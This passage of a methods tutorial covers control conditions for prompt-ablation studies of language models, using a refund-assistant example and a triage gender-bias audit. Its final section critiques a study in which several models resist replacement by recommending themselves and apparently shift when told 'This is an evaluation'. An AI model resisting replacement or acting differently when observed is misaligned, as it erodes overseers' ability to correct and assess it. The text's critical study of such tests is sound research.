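The other is the filler's content, because a remark about office walls may make the assistant more cautious, which would offset some of the approvals gained by removing the returns. The sham filler should reveal such an effect, but it is one sentence further from the policy, and Rastogi's results show that the same irrelevant sentence can have different effects in different places.

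To decide between these explanations, the shop can rewrite the policy sentence to stand on its own in every version, including the full prompt. If the net effects become similar, say 13 and 12 points, the broken reference probably caused the gap. If they stay near 25 and 12, the filler's content is the better explanation.

The comparison needs more runs, though. With 400 per version, the difference between the old gap and the new one has a standard error of about

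4.9 × √2 = 6.9 points

so even if the gap closed completely, the change would be less than two standard errors. Using 1,600 runs per version in both experiments would halve the standard error.

The repair also lets the shop swap the target sentence and the Tuesday line in half the runs of every version, because the policy sentence no longer refers to the sentence before it. The real and sham edits then occur equally often in each position.

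#### Do the side effects add up?

Subtracting a sham's effect assumes that deleting a harmless sentence causes the same disturbance whether or not the nine returns are in the prompt. The shop can check this by running another version without either sentence. If the effects add, approval should be

40 + 30 + 5 = 75%

Du measures departures from this prediction with

Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

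where Y is the average result and the two numbers show whether the researcher made each edit. In the refund example, Y(0,0) is 40%, Y(1,0) is 70%, Y(0,1) is 45% and Y(1,1) is the approval rate without either sentence. If that rate were 85%, Δ would be 10 points, and the sham's 5 points would be a poor estimate of the disturbance to subtract.

Such combined effects do occur. In Du's main sample, 89 of the 1,190 wrong answers became correct only when Du both added the missing evidence and deleted irrelevant passages, so testing each edit alone would have missed these cases.

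### The noise floor

If the assistant approves with probability p, two separate runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For the full refund prompt, this is

2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 48%

Comparing one run of the full prompt with one run after deletion gives an expected flip rate of

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 54%

The flip rate rises by only 6 points, although approval rises by 30. When answers to the same prompt vary this much, comparing approval rates is better. Flip rates are more useful when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

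Researchers often set the *temperature* to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token at each step. This reduces the noise but may not remove it. As a control, *EQUITRIAGE* sent 500 patient descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice at this setting and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. The two answers differed in 2 of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%, interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Changing the patient's name and gender altered 11.7% of the answers, so noise explains little of that result.

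The repeat-run control covered only this model. However, the audit also ran both versions of every patient description with the name, age and gender removed. The two versions had differed only in name and gender, so removing those details should have made them identical. If it did, the flip rates in the last column are another measure of noise:

| Model | Flip rate after changing name and gender | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
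|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

*EQUITRIAGE* uses this condition to test whether hiding a patient's identity reduces bias, but it can also be read as a measurement of noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, apparently identical prompts produced different answers about as often as prompts with different names and genders did, or more often. These models' flip rates alone are therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. All three rates exceed the 5% threshold that the researchers set for chance variation before the study, but such a threshold has to suit each model.

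For DeepSeek, the direction of the flips is better evidence. When the name and gender changed, flips in which the woman was rated less urgent were 2.15 times as common as flips in which the man was rated less urgent. With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00, as we would expect from noise.

#### Keeping the conditions comparable

Differences in how the researchers run the model can also look like effects of an edit. In *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of Gemini's answers and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped 11.7%. The single changes used a different hosting service from the main experiment. If the original answers came from the main experiment's service, switching services could have caused some of the extra flips. DeepSeek ran on one service throughout and showed no such excess, with flip rates of 11.0%, 9.9% and 12.0%. The repeat-run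 control can't settle this for Gemini because both of its runs used the single changes' service.

The date of each run also matters, because companies can update a model without notice. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which gave models impossible engineering problems, started the versions of a prompt 20 to 45 seconds apart so that they all ran in the same period. The shop could do the same, or run the versions in random order, instead of finishing 400 deletions on Monday and starting the fillers on Thursday.

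#### Choosing fillers in advance

The shop should also fix its fillers before seeing any results. Suppose that the target sentence has no effect and that the shop tries five fillers, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

If the shop reports only the filler that "worked", readers can't tell that it had several chances to find an effect.

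The choice of controls can change a study's conclusion. In an experiment on a model's internal layers, *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) compared the harm from a targeted deletion with the harm from random deletions. The interval for the effect included zero with the original eight random controls, excluded it with another eight, and included it again with all sixteen. The paper treats the result as inconclusive. Choosing only the second eight after seeing the results would have produced a positive finding.

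### Applying the table to a test of self-preservation

Safety researchers also edit prompts to test whether models *scheme*, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that such studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. They suggest comparing a story about shutdown with a harmless story that contains the same conflict. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert might learn that another is better. If it wavers as it does in the shutdown story, conflicting instructions may explain the behaviour without any wish to survive.

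*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested how 23 models respond to the prospect of replacement. In 1,000 scenarios, a company considers replacing an AI system with one that scores slightly higher on average. Each model answers twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends the system it is playing both times. This rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for one version of Grok 4.

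Noise is a poor explanation for most of the high rates. If a model changed its recommendation at random, it would also often argue against itself in both roles. Qwen3-30B-Instruct showed self-preservation in 76.6% of scenarios and the opposite in only 0.1%.

The other explanations are harder to exclude. The study's main conditions correspond roughly to the edits in a sentence ablation:

| Condition in the study | Closest edit | What remains open |
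|---|---|---|
| Same scores, opposite role | Replacement text on the same subject | Whether the model protects itself or argues for its assigned side |
| Many wordings of each role | Paraphrase | Whether wording shared by a whole role affects the answer |
| Outside evaluator with no system prompt | Deletion | Whether the missing prompt or the missing role matters |
| Added line about being honest, helpful and harmless | Filler | Whether another neutral line would also have little effect |

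#### Role and wording

Migliarini and colleagues use 107 templates, which reduces the risk that one odd phrase produces the result. But the two roles use different sets of templates. One question to the old system is "Should we fight to retain it?", while one to the new system is whether to "finalize your adoption immediately". The layout also changes, because each model's own scores appear in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's message, and the other system's scores appear in the message. Averaging over templates doesn't remove consistent differences between the roles.

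A model could also get a high self-preservation rate just by arguing for whichever system it has been told to represent. Some templates encourage this by telling the model to speak as the system described. To test this explanation, we could tell the model that it speaks for the supplier of the old payroll software, then for the supplier of the new one, keeping the scores the same. If its recommendation reversed as often as in the original test, advocacy would be enough to explain the original result. Migliarini and colleagues caution that the rate doesn't reveal a model's motivations.

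The outside evaluator helps show which role causes the inconsistency. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gave the same recommendation as the evaluator in about 32% of scenarios when it played the old system and 87% when it played the new one. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the old system's resistance to replacement. But the evaluator version has no system prompt and puts both sets of scores in the user's message. A better match would keep a system prompt with the old system's scores but describe that system in the third person.

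#### Added sentences

Migliarini and colleagues also added single sentences to the system prompt. These are the self-preservation rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B:

| Added content | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The assistant is honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| The company will also ask a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
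| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |

Repeated runs without an added sentence had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for the Instruct version and 14.9 for the Thinking version. The Thinking version's drop of 13.5 points after "This is an evaluation" is less than one standard deviation. Migliarini and colleagues attribute it to the model recognising a test, but chance could plausibly explain it. The drop of 16.5 points after the sentence about fine-tuning is only slightly more than one standard deviation.

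For the Instruct version, the sentence about fine-tuning lowered the rate by 8.7 points, well beyond that variation. The line about being honest, helpful and harmless barely changed the rate, so the drop is unlikely to come from just adding a sentence. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the model resists replacement less when it can see the new system as a continuation of itself. But a fine-tuned version of the old system is also likely to fit the company's existing software, which is an ordinary reason to upgrade. Testing a sentence that says the new system works with all the company's existing software, without mentioning any relation to the old model, would help separate these two explanations.
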